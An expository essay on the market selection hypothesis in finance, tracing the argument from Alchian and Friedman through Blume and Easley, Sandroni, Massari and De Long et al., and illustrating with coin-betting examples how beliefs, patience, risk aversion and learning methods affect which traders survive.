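# The Market Selection Hypothesis: Do Financial Markets Drive Out Inaccurate and Cautious Traders?

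## What the market selection hypothesis says

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that financial markets shift wealth from traders who forecast badly to those who forecast well, until only the good forecasters influence prices. This happens through trade, as people who disagree about the future take opposite sides of a bet, and over many bets the money tends to end up with whoever judged the odds better. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace the phrase to their own work, which began in 1981, and ask whether markets redirect resources towards "rational" decision-makers.

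If markets drive out inaccurate traders, economists can describe prices as though every trader knew the true odds, without assuming that they all do. The same reasoning seems to imply that markets also drive out traders who forecast well but bet cautiously, since the wealth of bolder rivals may grow faster. That claim needs a separate argument, because these traders' forecasts are accurate.

### Firms that act as if they maximized profit

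Economists first made the argument about firms. Critics of the standard theory of the firm had objected that managers lack the information and tools to calculate how to maximize profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) agreed and went further. He argued that under uncertainty no one could follow the instruction to "maximize profit", because every action has a spread of possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which to choose.

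Whatever its managers intended, a firm stays in business if it makes profits and disappears if it makes losses. Alchian wrote that "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits" are the mark of success. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can succeed without much effort if they make even less.

He illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving, even though none of the travelers planned their route. Economists can make predictions in the same way. Suppose wages rise and every businessman insists that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labor anyway.

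Alchian did not think that survival proves skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops once the two players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years. If players pass the game on to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. So a firm's survival for a hundred years is not evidence of foresight unless we know how many firms started out. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people rather than careful ones, which is in tension with later work that built on his paper.

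Stephen Enke drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian in 1951, replacing positive profits with maximum profits. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he wrote that economists can sometimes make aggregate predictions "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits".

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, gave this version its best-known form. He wrote that the leaves of a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight. An expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, and he would not be an expert if he could not get much the same result in some other way. Similarly, firms may make decisions out of habit or by pure chance. A firm whose decisions happen to match what a well-informed maximizer would do earns the resources to expand, while other firms shrink unless somebody outside keeps putting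 money in. Friedman concluded that economists may assume maximization as a summary of the conditions for survival. He thought it more important, however, that economists had applied the assumption countless times without its implications failing.

The shift from "positive" to "maximum" may help explain Alchian's odd reputation. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, notes that evolutionary economists praise Alchian's article for reviving their way of theorizing, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of the maximization principle.

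### Koopmans's objection

Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that this was a poor way to build a theory. If natural selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, he argued, economists should "postulate that basis itself" by modeling how firms grow and fail, and then see whether the survivors are maximizers. Selection implies maximization only in certain circumstances, and economists can't discover which ones if they assume maximization from the start.

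Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, built the kind of model that Koopmans had asked for, and their results supported the objection. When firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, selection favors profit maximizers, as Friedman claimed. But the economy may not approach an efficient use of its resources, because prices change as firms grow and shrink, so the usual welfare conclusions do not follow. When firms can also attract outside investment, even Friedman's claim may fail.

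In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that firms that maximize the expected discounted sum of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, a result Blume and Easley describe in their survey. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever. If new entrants are varied enough, nearly all the firms still operating after a long time are ones that did not maximize this sum.

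### From firms to stock prices

Economists first used the selection argument to ask whether firms maximize profit. In finance, they used it to ask whether asset prices are right, and the trait under selection became the accuracy of traders' beliefs.

In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Fama (1965) defended the theory that past price changes don't help predict future ones. An obvious difficulty for the theory is that opinions spread. One eager buyer attracts others, and their buying pushes a share's price above its intrinsic value, the value that the company's prospects justify. Fama answered that sophisticated traders would notice and sell the share, or sell it short (borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later). Enough of these traders could end a bubble early or prevent it. He thought their resources mattered more than their number, and that one well-informed, well-funded specialist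 in each security might be enough.

This leaves open why well-informed traders should also be well funded. Paul Cootner had offered an answer in 1964. He wrote that any group consistently better than average at forecasting stock prices "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so would pull the price toward the true value. This is the full market selection hypothesis, and it supplies the step missing from Fama's argument. Cootner stated it without proof, and proofs that it holds under certain conditions came decades later.

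Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, say that people often credit the argument to Friedman, wrongly in their view. They also distinguish it from two other reasons why a market price might be a good forecast. The errors of many traders can offset one another in the price, making it more accurate than any single trader, and traders can learn from prices what other people know. Selection requires neither, and wealth can move toward accurate traders even if nobody changes her mind.

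### The terms of the theory

Later theorists worked with markets much simpler than a stock exchange. In a simple example, traders bet on a coin that is flipped once a period. An Arrow security is an asset that pays one unit if a named event happens and nothing otherwise, so this market needs two, one for heads and one for tails. Markets are complete when traders can bet on every event, either with an Arrow security for each event or by combining other assets to get the same payoff. In incomplete markets, traders cannot make some bets, so an accurate trader may be unable to profit from what she knows.

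Arrow securities also give a clear meaning to a "correct" price. Suppose the total amount of goods is the same whichever way the coin lands, and everybody knows that heads has a 60% chance. Then, with the two prices scaled to add up to one, the heads security costs 0.60. Blume and Easley assume a constant total so that prices can match probabilities in this way. If the economy were poorer after tails, people would pay extra for the security that pays off after tails, and its price would be higher than the probability of tails.

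A trader's discount factor is the weight she puts on next period's utility relative to this period's. The higher the factor, the more patient she is and the more she saves. For example, a trader with logarithmic utility gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of consumption. If her discount factor is 0.95, she consumes 5% of her wealth each period and reinvests the rest.

A trader vanishes if her share of consumption or wealth tends to zero, survives if it does not, and dominates if it tends to one. These terms describe the limit as time goes to infinity, so a trader who loses only a tenth of her share every century still vanishes. Blume and Easley also allow for survivors who regain a sizeable share again and again forever, but so rarely that the fraction of time they hold it tends to zero.

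### Average return and growth rate

Alchian's question about averages and spreads has a definite answer when a bettor reinvests her winnings, and most of the later disputes depend on that answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor who stakes a dollar on heads either wins a dollar or loses it. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave people $25 and half an hour to bet on such a coin. The bettor gains an average of 20 cents on each dollar staked, so the average return on her wealth rises in proportion to the share she stakes.

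Wealth that compounds behaves differently, because gains and losses multiply. Five flips typically bring three heads and two tails. A bettor who stakes 40% of her wealth each time multiplies it by 1.4 three times and by 0.6 twice, which leaves her with 98.8% of what she had. A bettor who stakes 20% multiplies her wealth by 1.2 three times and by 0.8 twice, and gains 10.6%. The growth rate of wealth measures this effect as the expected natural logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies wealth. For a bettor who stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth on this coin, it equals 0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*).

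*The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, gives the player $100 and 300 coin flips to bet on. Betting $1 on every flip earns $60 on average. The table shows the results of betting a fixed share of wealth instead. Its last column gives the outcome of a typical run, with 180 heads and 120 tails.

| Share of wealth staked | Average return per bet | Growth rate per bet | $100 after a typical 300 flips |
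|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% | about $9,100 |
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% | about $42,000 |
| 40% | +8% | −0.2% | about $48 |
| 60% | +12% | −8.5% | less than a millionth of a cent |

The 40% bettor has twice the average return of the 20% bettor, yet she typically loses half her money. Her average wealth after 300 flips is about a trillion dollars, but almost all of that average comes from a few extremely lucky runs that she will almost certainly never see.

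The growth rate peaks where 0.6/(1 + *f*) equals 0.4/(1 − *f*), at a stake of 20%. At even money, the stake that maximizes growth is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Economists call this the Kelly rule, after Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy communication line and bets at fair odds. He proved that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the line transmits information.

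*Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) gives the general rule for a biased coin. Ruin is certain in the long run if the stake is above a critical level, while wealth grows without bound if it is below that level. For this coin the critical stake is about 39%. Even the Kelly stake brings steep losses along the way, so some gamblers stake a fixed part of it, which is called fractional Kelly. The 10% row is half Kelly.

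The table shows an ambiguity in Friedman's essay. He wrote that firms act as if they maximized "expected returns", and said in a footnote that this could mean either expected utility or average money receipts, though he thought the latter perhaps suited firms better. He set the choice aside as not basic to his argument, but it is basic to selection, because a bettor who maximizes average receipts on this coin stakes everything on every flip and loses it all on the first tails.

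### Wrong beliefs, caution and fixed rules

A trader can miss the 20% stake because she is wrong about the coin. Suppose she follows the Kelly rule but thinks heads has a 70% chance. She stakes 40%, and her wealth shrinks. She is still rational in one standard sense, because she maximizes expected utility given her beliefs. Blume and Easley stress that this kind of rationality does not restrict a trader's sequence of forecasts.

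Relative entropy measures how wrong she is. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to the probability she believes in. A belief of 70% gives 0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.0226, and a correct belief gives zero. Her growth rate falls short of the best possible 2.01% by exactly her relative entropy, 2.26%, which gives the −0.2% in the table.

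A cautious trader knows that the chance of heads is 60% but stakes less than 20% of her wealth. The usual measure of caution is relative risk aversion, which describes how strongly a trader dislikes putting a given share of her wealth at risk. (For a utility function *u* of consumption *c*, it is −*c* *u*″(*c*)/*u*′(*c*).) A trader with a value of zero cares only about the average outcome and stakes everything. A trader with a value of one has logarithmic utility and stakes 20%, the Kelly stake. A trader with a value of two stakes about 10%. Caution can also come from doubt about the odds. A trader who thinks that the chance of heads is between 55% and 65%, and who plans for the worst case, will stake 10% even with logarithmic utility.

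Other traders follow a fixed rule, such as "always put a tenth on heads", without consulting beliefs or preferences. Alchian thought much business practice worked this way. He saw conventional markups and orthodox accounting ratios as rules copied from what had once worked for somebody.

On this coin, a cautious trader, a rule-follower and a trader who wrongly believes heads has a 55% chance can all stake 10% of their wealth and grow at 1.5% a flip. If the odds were fixed, their wealth would not distinguish them. In a market, the traders' own money sets the price, so the odds move. When the heads security rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the trader who believes in 55% sees no reason to bet. The cautious trader keeps buying until the price reaches 0.60. At that price, the rule-follower still puts a tenth of her wealth on heads, though the bet now has an average return of zero and a growth rate of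 about −0.3% a flip.

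## The case that traders with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth

The strongest support for the market selection hypothesis comes from two papers. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed that if traders are equally patient and choose for themselves how much to save, those who predict most accurately become the most prosperous. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a much wider class of economies with complete markets, and proved that whether a trader survives depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on her attitude to risk.

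Blume and Easley's earlier work, from 1992, pointed to a weaker conclusion for traders who all follow the same savings rule. In their model, as Sandroni recounts, a trader who follows the Kelly rule eventually owns everything. If nobody follows it, the most accurate trader may lose, for example because her caution takes her bets further from the Kelly rule than a rival's mistakes take his. The later theorems remove this possibility by letting traders choose how much to save.

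### A market with two traders

The coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates the mechanism. Two traders have logarithmic utility, the same discount factor and equal wealth, but one correctly believes that heads has a 60% chance and the other believes 50%. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their investments in proportion to their beliefs, so the accurate trader puts 60% of her investment into the heads security and the mistaken trader puts in 50% of his.

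Together they put 55% of all the money on heads, so the opening price is 0.55. In general, the price in this market is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

If the coin lands heads, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 54.5%. If it lands tails, her share falls to 0.5 × 0.4/0.45, or 44.4%.

Suppose a statistician watches the coin but never bets. She thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 60% or 50%, so her forecast for the first flip is 55%. After a head, she revises her view by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Her probability that the chance of heads is 60% becomes 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 54.5%. The same calculation gave the accurate trader's share of wealth, and the two match after every later flip, so the price always equals the statistician's forecast. Blume and Easley conclude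 that "the market is a Bayesian learner", even though neither trader ever changes her mind.

Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by an average of 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or 0.0201, per period, which is the relative entropy of the mistaken trader's belief. The mistaken trader's wealth divided by her rival's halves about every 34 periods on average. After 100 flips with 60 heads, she has about 12% of the wealth and the price is 0.588. In about 18% of 100-flip runs, though, luck would leave her the richer of the two.

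Selection can also make a price less accurate. Suppose the two traders put the probability at 50% and 75%. With equal wealth they set an opening price of 0.625, which is closer to the truth than either belief because their errors partly offset. But the 50% belief has the lower relative entropy (0.0201, against 0.0541), so the trader who holds it ends up with the wealth and the price moves to 0.50. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley conclude that in the long run a market can be no better informed than its fittest trader.

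### The general result

Traders with other utility functions do not bet in proportion to their beliefs, so the general proof instead uses marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a trader gets from a little more consumption.

In a complete market, a trader can buy consumption for delivery after any particular history, such as heads, heads, tails. She keeps buying until one more unit is worth no more to her than its price. What that unit is worth to her depends on three things multiplied together: her discount factor *β* raised to the number of periods *t*, the probability *p* that she gives to the history, and her marginal utility *u*′(*c*) if it happens. All traders face the same price for that unit. Dividing one trader's condition by another's therefore cancels the price:

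*u*₁′(*c*₁) / *u*₂′(*c*₂) = *K* × (*β*₂/*β*₁)ᵗ × (*p*₂/*p*₁)

Here *K* is a constant that reflects what the traders started with.

The next step is to take logarithms and divide by *t*. The constant then fades away, and the share of heads settles at its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio ends up growing each period by

(log *β*₂ − relative entropy of trader 2's belief) − (log *β*₁ − relative entropy of trader 1's belief).

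Blume and Easley call the quantity in each bracket the trader's survival index. It is the logarithm of her discount factor minus the relative entropy of her belief.

If trader 1 has the lower index, the ratio of her marginal utility to trader 2's grows without limit. Trader 2's marginal utility cannot go to zero, because she can never consume more than the economy's total resources, which stay below a fixed ceiling. Trader 1's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, so her consumption goes to zero.

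It follows that a trader vanishes if anyone else in the market has a higher survival index. If a single trader has the highest index, all the others vanish and prices converge to those implied by her beliefs. When traders are equally patient and at least one knows the true odds, everyone with a mistaken fixed belief vanishes and prices come to reflect the true odds.

The derivation also shows why attitudes to risk do not affect which traders survive. Suppose a trader's marginal utility rises a million-fold. Her consumption falls to a millionth of its earlier level if she has logarithmic utility, and to a thousandth if her relative risk aversion is two. Risk aversion affects how fast consumption shrinks, but in both cases consumption tends to zero as marginal utility grows without limit. A cautious trader who knows the odds and is as patient as her rivals has the highest possible index for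 that level of patience, so her caution does not make her vanish.

The result also holds when the chance of each outcome depends on earlier ones. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% after a head and 40% after a tail. A trader who always believes the chance is 50% is right about the long-run frequency of heads, but she still vanishes against an equally patient trader who has noticed the pattern. Survival depends on the error in each forecast given what has already happened, averaged over time, and hers is again 0.0201.

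### What the theorem assumes

The argument assumes complete markets, so that the price cancels, and a limit on total resources, so that marginal utility cannot fall to zero. If the economy grows fast enough, attitudes to risk can also affect which traders survive.

Traders' preferences matter too. Blume and Easley assume that traders maximize expected utility summed over periods, and that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, notes that the hypothesis can fail when utility is not summed this way. Every trader must also assign some probability to every possible event, or a single surprise could ruin her.

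Finally, the theorem assumes a finite number of traders. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, uses an example to show why. If 1,024 people are each certain of a different sequence of ten coin flips, one of them will be right about every flip, while someone who knows the coin is fair gave that sequence only a 1 in 1,024 chance. If the number of mistaken traders is fixed and the flips never end, each of those traders will eventually be wrong, but with enough different opinions, there is always someone who has been right so far.

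Massari builds a market around draws from an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Each ball drawn goes back in with another of the same color. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader permanently believes in some fixed chance of red, and together the unskilled traders hold every possible such belief. If relative risk aversion is below one, the market drives out the skilled traders.

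The skilled traders lose their wealth because the unskilled traders save more. The share of red balls in the urn eventually settles down, and an unskilled trader whose belief matches it has been right by luck. Together, the unskilled traders' beliefs imply the same odds as the skilled traders' beliefs, so neither group is more accurate. But each unskilled trader expects high returns from her own bets, and people with low risk aversion save more when they expect high returns. Prices of short-lived assets still become correct, even though the traders who knew the odds have lost their wealth.

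### When patience outweighs accuracy

Sandroni's result compares traders who are equally patient, but the survival index also shows how much patience it takes to make up for inaccurate beliefs. The table shows how patient a trader with inaccurate beliefs must be to drive out an accurate trader whose discount factor is 0.95.

| Rival's belief in heads (truth 60%) | Relative entropy | Discount factor the rival needs |
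|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0051 | above 0.955 |
| 50% | 0.0201 | above 0.969 |
| 70% | 0.0226 | above 0.972 |
| 40% | 0.0811 | impossible |

A rival who believes the probability is 50% wins if her discount factor is above about 0.969, which is 0.95 multiplied by the exponential of 0.0201. With logarithmic utility, she then consumes about 3% of her wealth each period, while the accurate trader consumes 5%. She loses money to the accurate trader on average, but her higher saving more than makes up for it. The price then converges to the wrong value, 0.50, even though the accurate trader knew the odds from the start.

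Halving a trader's error from ten percentage points to five cuts the extra patience she needs to offset it by about three quarters, so a trader who puts the probability at 55% needs only slightly more patience than her rival. But patience is limited, because a discount factor must be below one. A trader who has the odds backwards and puts the probability at 40% cannot save enough to survive against this rival.

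### Traders who learn

So far each trader has held a fixed view of how the coin behaves. Real traders learn, and the theory also ranks different ways of learning.

The easiest case is a Bayesian trader with logarithmic utility who considers a short list of possible odds, one of which is correct. Her wealth grows as if she had divided her money at the start among several people, each betting according to a different item on the list. If she initially gives the correct odds a probability of one quarter, she always has at least a quarter of the wealth she would have had if she had known them from the start. Learning costs her some money at first, but never more than three quarters of that wealth, so she survives.

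A trader who starts with no short list must estimate the odds from scratch, which costs more. Suppose a market has three possible outcomes, two of which are equally likely. A trader who knows this has to estimate only one number, while a rival who doesn't has to estimate two. Both eventually learn the true odds, so their average errors tend to zero and, if they are equally patient, their survival indices are equal. But Blume and Easley show that the trader with more to estimate still vanishes.

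She vanishes because she learns more slowly. After *t* periods, each number that a Bayesian trader has to estimate lowers her log wealth by about ½ log *t* relative to a trader who knows the odds. The trader with two numbers to estimate therefore falls behind the trader with one by about ½ log *t*. Her wealth relative to that trader's shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, so it becomes about ten times smaller when the number of periods grows a hundredfold.

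Open-mindedness is a disadvantage only when the narrower view is correct. If the two outcomes are not equally likely, the trader who was certain of equal odds never learns the true odds. Her losses then grow in proportion to *t*, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log *t*, so she is the one who vanishes.

### Why a tie does not guarantee survival

A trader vanishes if somebody else has a higher index, but the joint highest index does not guarantee survival. Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin. The pessimist believes that heads has a one-third chance, and the optimist believes it has a two-thirds chance. They are equally wrong, so their indices are the same. With logarithmic utility, each head doubles the optimist's wealth relative to the pessimist's and each tail halves it. If they start equally rich, the optimist is 1,024 times richer once there have been ten more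 heads than tails. As the flips continue, the lead of heads or tails eventually passes any given number and later returns to zero, again and again. Both traders survive, but each keeps coming close to owning everything, and the price never settles.

With more than three possible outcomes, a trader who ties for the highest index may still see her share of wealth shrink toward zero. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley consider a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of her rivals'. She keeps a sizeable share only while every outcome has come up about as often as expected. If the counts stray far in any direction, some rival will have bet more heavily than she did on the outcomes that came up more often.

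Whether the counts keep returning to their expected levels depends on the number of outcomes. With two or three outcomes, the gaps between actual and expected counts follow a random walk in one or two dimensions, which keeps coming back close to its starting point. With four outcomes, the walk has three dimensions and eventually moves away and does not return, and the trader in the middle loses her wealth. Her beliefs could even be exactly right, in which case she ties with her rivals only because she is less patient. Prices may then be close to correct only a finite number of times.

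### Massari's correction

The 2006 paper also made a mistake about traders whose forecasts are almost equally accurate. According to one of its theorems, if each trader's relative entropies are summed over all periods and the gap between two traders' sums grows without limit, the trader with the larger sum vanishes. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample.

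In another example from his 2017 paper, a third trader joins the optimist and the pessimist who are betting on a fair coin. She copies the beliefs of whichever of them is richer. When they are equally rich, she believes that heads has a 50% chance, which is correct. Her forecasts are therefore never less accurate than either rival's, and they are more accurate whenever the rivals are equally rich. Yet her share of the wealth shrinks toward zero, whereas the 2006 theorem would imply that she ends up with all of it.

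She loses her money at the ties. When a coin toss breaks a tie, the new leader is the rival who had given the result a two-thirds chance. She had given it one half, so her wealth relative to his falls by a quarter. She then copies him and keeps pace until the next tie, when she loses ground in the same way. If all three start with equal wealth, she has less than 6% of the leader's wealth after ten ties, and the number of ties has no limit.

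Neither rival beats her in a head-to-head comparison, because she is repeatedly far richer than whichever of them is behind. Sandroni's measure, which averages errors over time, does not detect her failure either. Massari therefore compares each trader with all the others at once. He multiplies the probability that each trader gave to the full sequence of events so far by her discount factor raised to the power *t*. A trader vanishes if and only if this number becomes negligible as a share of the sum over all traders.

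If all traders are equally patient, the sum works like the forecast of a Bayesian who initially gave some weight to every trader's beliefs. Massari also proved that prices stay within fixed multiples of this sum whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. The parallel between markets and Bayes' rule therefore holds approximately even when utility is not logarithmic, as Blume and Easley conjectured in 1993.

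The survival index theorem still holds after the correction, because the older measure fails only when the gap in log-likelihood grows more slowly than time. When survival indices differ, the gap grows in proportion to time.

Massari also found that accuracy alone does not determine the order in which losing traders fade. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One has logarithmic utility and believes the chance of heads is 60%, while the other has relative risk aversion of five and believes it is 70%. With nobody else in the market, the trader who believes 60% drives the other out. If a trader who knows the coin is fair joins them, both mistaken traders vanish, but the more accurate of the two now fades faster. Her consumption shrinks by about 2.0% a period, compared with about 1.7% for the less accurate trader, whose greater risk aversion makes consumption fall more slowly.

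### Bayesian and no-regret learners

Computer scientists often judge learning algorithms by regret. In a market, regret is how far a trader's log wealth falls short of what she would have had with the best fixed division of her money, chosen with hindsight. With a no-regret algorithm, average regret per period approaches zero whatever sequence of events occurs. Unlike a Bayesian trader, a trader who uses such an algorithm doesn't need a list of possible odds.

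Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, connected regret with market selection. They showed that for traders who start equally rich, the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth equals the difference in their regrets at every date. A trader therefore survives if and only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. (They use a stricter definition of survival than Blume and Easley, under which a trader's share must stay above some positive level.)

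Even a trader who knows the true odds has some regret, because the coin rarely lands heads exactly as often as expected. Her regret averages about one half, however long she trades. The table compares her with several kinds of learner.

| Trader | How regret grows over time | Result against a trader who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | stays constant on average | survives |
| Bayesian whose short list includes the true odds | stays constant on average | survives |
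| Bayesian who estimates the odds from scratch | like log *t* | vanishes |
| Good no-regret algorithm | like log *t* | vanishes |
| Bayesian whose short list omits the true odds | in proportion to *t* | vanishes |

Low regret is not enough for survival if a rival's regret stays constant. If an algorithm's regret grows like log *t*, its average shortfall per period tends to zero, but its wealth relative to that rival's still falls roughly like 1/*t*. If two traders' regrets both grow like log *t*, the one with the larger multiple of log *t* vanishes.

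A Bayesian's advantage depends on her list including the true odds. If they are missing, she settles on the closest odds listed and keeps losing at a steady rate, so any no-regret algorithm eventually drives her out. Easley and colleagues simulated this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The closest odds on the Bayesian's list were 80%, while a no-regret algorithm chose from a list that included 70%. The Bayesian quickly settled on 80% and held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 periods. After a million periods, the algorithm held almost all of it.

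Small errors in updating can be just as harmful. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian who gives new evidence slightly too much weight in some periods and slightly too little in others, with equal probability. These errors average out to zero, but they compound. If the errors are 10%, one error in each direction multiplies the weight on old evidence by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. After a thousand periods, the oldest evidence typically has less than 1% of its original weight. Her beliefs keep moving with recent flips and never settle on the true odds.

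A Bayesian can also be slow to adapt when the odds change. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time for 10,000 flips and 50% of the time after that. Even if she has both possibilities on her list, she will be so sure of 60% after the first 10,000 flips that she needs roughly another 10,000 to change her mind. Easley and colleagues suggest adding a small amount, 1/*t*², to the probability of every item on the list after each update. This keeps any possibility from becoming too unlikely to recover, and in this example she would adapt in fewer than a thousand flips. If the odds never change, her regret still stays constant with high probability.

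They also propose a method for a trader who is unsure whether her list includes the true odds. She bets as a Bayesian while tracking how a no-regret algorithm would have done, and she switches to the algorithm permanently if she falls too far behind it. The gap required for a switch grows roughly like √*t*, so bad luck alone rarely triggers one. Her expected regret stays constant if her list includes the true odds. Otherwise, the method guarantees only that her regret grows no faster than roughly √*t*, which does not ensure that she survives against a rival who knows the odds.

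## The case that noise traders survive by taking more risk

A decade before Sandroni's theorem, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that noise traders could prosper because of their mistakes. Noise traders act on signals that carry no information, such as a stockbroker's tip or a pattern in a price chart. A noise trader who is too optimistic, or who underestimates risk, buys more of a risky asset than an accurate trader would. Risky assets usually pay more on average, so her mistake can raise her average return.

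De Long, Shleifer and colleagues made the argument in two papers with different assumptions. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) showed that noise traders can move prices and still earn higher average returns than accurate traders, but it held the number of noise traders fixed. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991) let wealth accumulate and concluded that noise traders can end up with most of it, but it assumed that they do not affect prices.

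### Traders who create their own risk

In the 1990 model, each trader lives for two periods. She invests when young, and when old she sells her assets to the next generation and spends the proceeds. Two assets pay the same certain dividend *r* every period. One always costs 1, because anyone can turn it into consumption goods and back. The other is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. If every trader were accurate, it would also cost 1.

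A share *μ* of the traders are noise traders. Each generation of them misjudges next period's price of the second asset by an amount *ρ*, which varies randomly around an average of *m* with standard deviation *σ*. The other traders, whom De Long and colleagues call sophisticated investors, know how much today's noise traders misjudge the price but not how much the next generation will.

That uncertainty stops sophisticated investors from fully correcting the price. If noise traders are pessimistic and the asset costs 0.90, a sophisticated investor would like to buy it and wait for the price to recover. But she has to sell next period, when noise traders may be even more pessimistic, so she buys only a moderate amount. Noise traders "create their own space" in the sense that the dividend is riskless and the asset is risky only because their opinions are unpredictable.

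The price works out as

*p* = 1 + *μ*(*ρ* − *m*)/(1 + *r*) + *μm*/*r* − 2*aμ*²*σ*²/(*r*(1 + *r*)²)

where *a* measures aversion to risk. (Traders maximize their average final wealth minus *a* times its variance.) The second term on the right is today's swing in mood, and the third is the effect of average optimism. The last is the discount that traders demand for the risk of future swings.

Suppose a period lasts a generation and *r* is 1, or 100%, which is about what 2% a year compounds to over 35 years. Half the traders are noise traders, who overestimate the price by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and *a* is 100. Optimism then adds 0.05 to the average price and risk subtracts 0.125, which leaves 0.925, so the asset is underpriced on average even though half the traders overestimate its price.

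Noise traders buy more of this cheap asset. Their average return exceeds that of sophisticated investors by

*m* − (1 + *r*)²(*m*² + *σ*²)/(2*aμσ*²)

which in the example is *m* − 4*m*² − 0.04. The table splits this into its parts for different degrees of optimism.

| Average overestimate | Gain from holding more | Loss from pushing up the price | Loss from bad timing | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
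| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The timing loss arises because noise traders buy most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high. Moderate optimists still earn more than rational traders. Pessimists never do, because they hold less of the asset that pays more, and extreme optimists don't either, because they push its price up too far.

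Wider swings in opinion can help noise traders. If the standard deviation of their opinions doubles to 0.20, the loss from pushing up the price falls to a quarter, because everyone takes smaller positions in a riskier asset. The loss from bad timing stays the same, because the smaller positions offset the worse timing that wider swings cause.

These numbers require traders to be extraordinarily risk-averse. If the risky asset is all that a trader owns, an *a* of 100 means a relative risk aversion of nearly 400. When noise is the only source of risk, no degree of optimism lets noise traders earn more unless *aμσ* exceeds (1 + *r*)². De Long and colleagues also consider an asset with an uncertain dividend, for which the result requires much less risk aversion. If the dividend has a standard deviation of 0.30, an *a* of 1 is enough, which means a relative risk aversion of about four. Noise traders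 then earn more if they overestimate the price by between 0.03 and 0.33 on average.

Noise traders' higher returns do not make them better off, because the extra risk outweighs the extra money. A sophisticated investor could copy their portfolios but chooses not to. The extra money comes from whoever owned the asset when noise traders first appeared, since its average price then fell from 1 to 0.925.

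De Long and colleagues offered closed-end funds as evidence. Such a fund owns a portfolio of shares and passes on the dividends, so it should cost the same as the portfolio. Yet these funds have often sold for much less, and the discounts on different funds tend to rise and fall together. Anyone who buys a fund at a discount risks having to sell it at a wider one. In 1973 Burton Malkiel recommended funds selling at 20–30% discounts, and he said the danger was that the discounts would widen. The theory also explains how new funds get started, since their founders can sell them at a premium when noise traders are unusually optimistic. But as De Long and colleagues admit, it doesn't explain why nobody breaks up a fund as soon as a discount appears.

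### Imitators and newcomers

De Long and colleagues recognized that a higher average return does not guarantee survival. They warned that noise traders might have a small chance of great wealth but be "poor virtually for certain", and said they had no tractable way to test this in a model where noise traders move prices.

They asked instead which strategy would attract imitators if a few members of each new generation switched to whichever strategy earned more in the last one. In the example with an average overestimate of 0.10, noise traders earn more than sophisticated investors if they make up over 40% of the market, and their share then grows until they dominate it. Below 40% their share shrinks, because prices barely move when noise traders are few, so sophisticated investors bet heavily against them. If dividends are uncertain too, sophisticated investors stay cautious even when noise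 traders are rare. Optimistic noise traders then keep a lasting share of the market, and for some values of *a* and *σ* they take over almost all of it.

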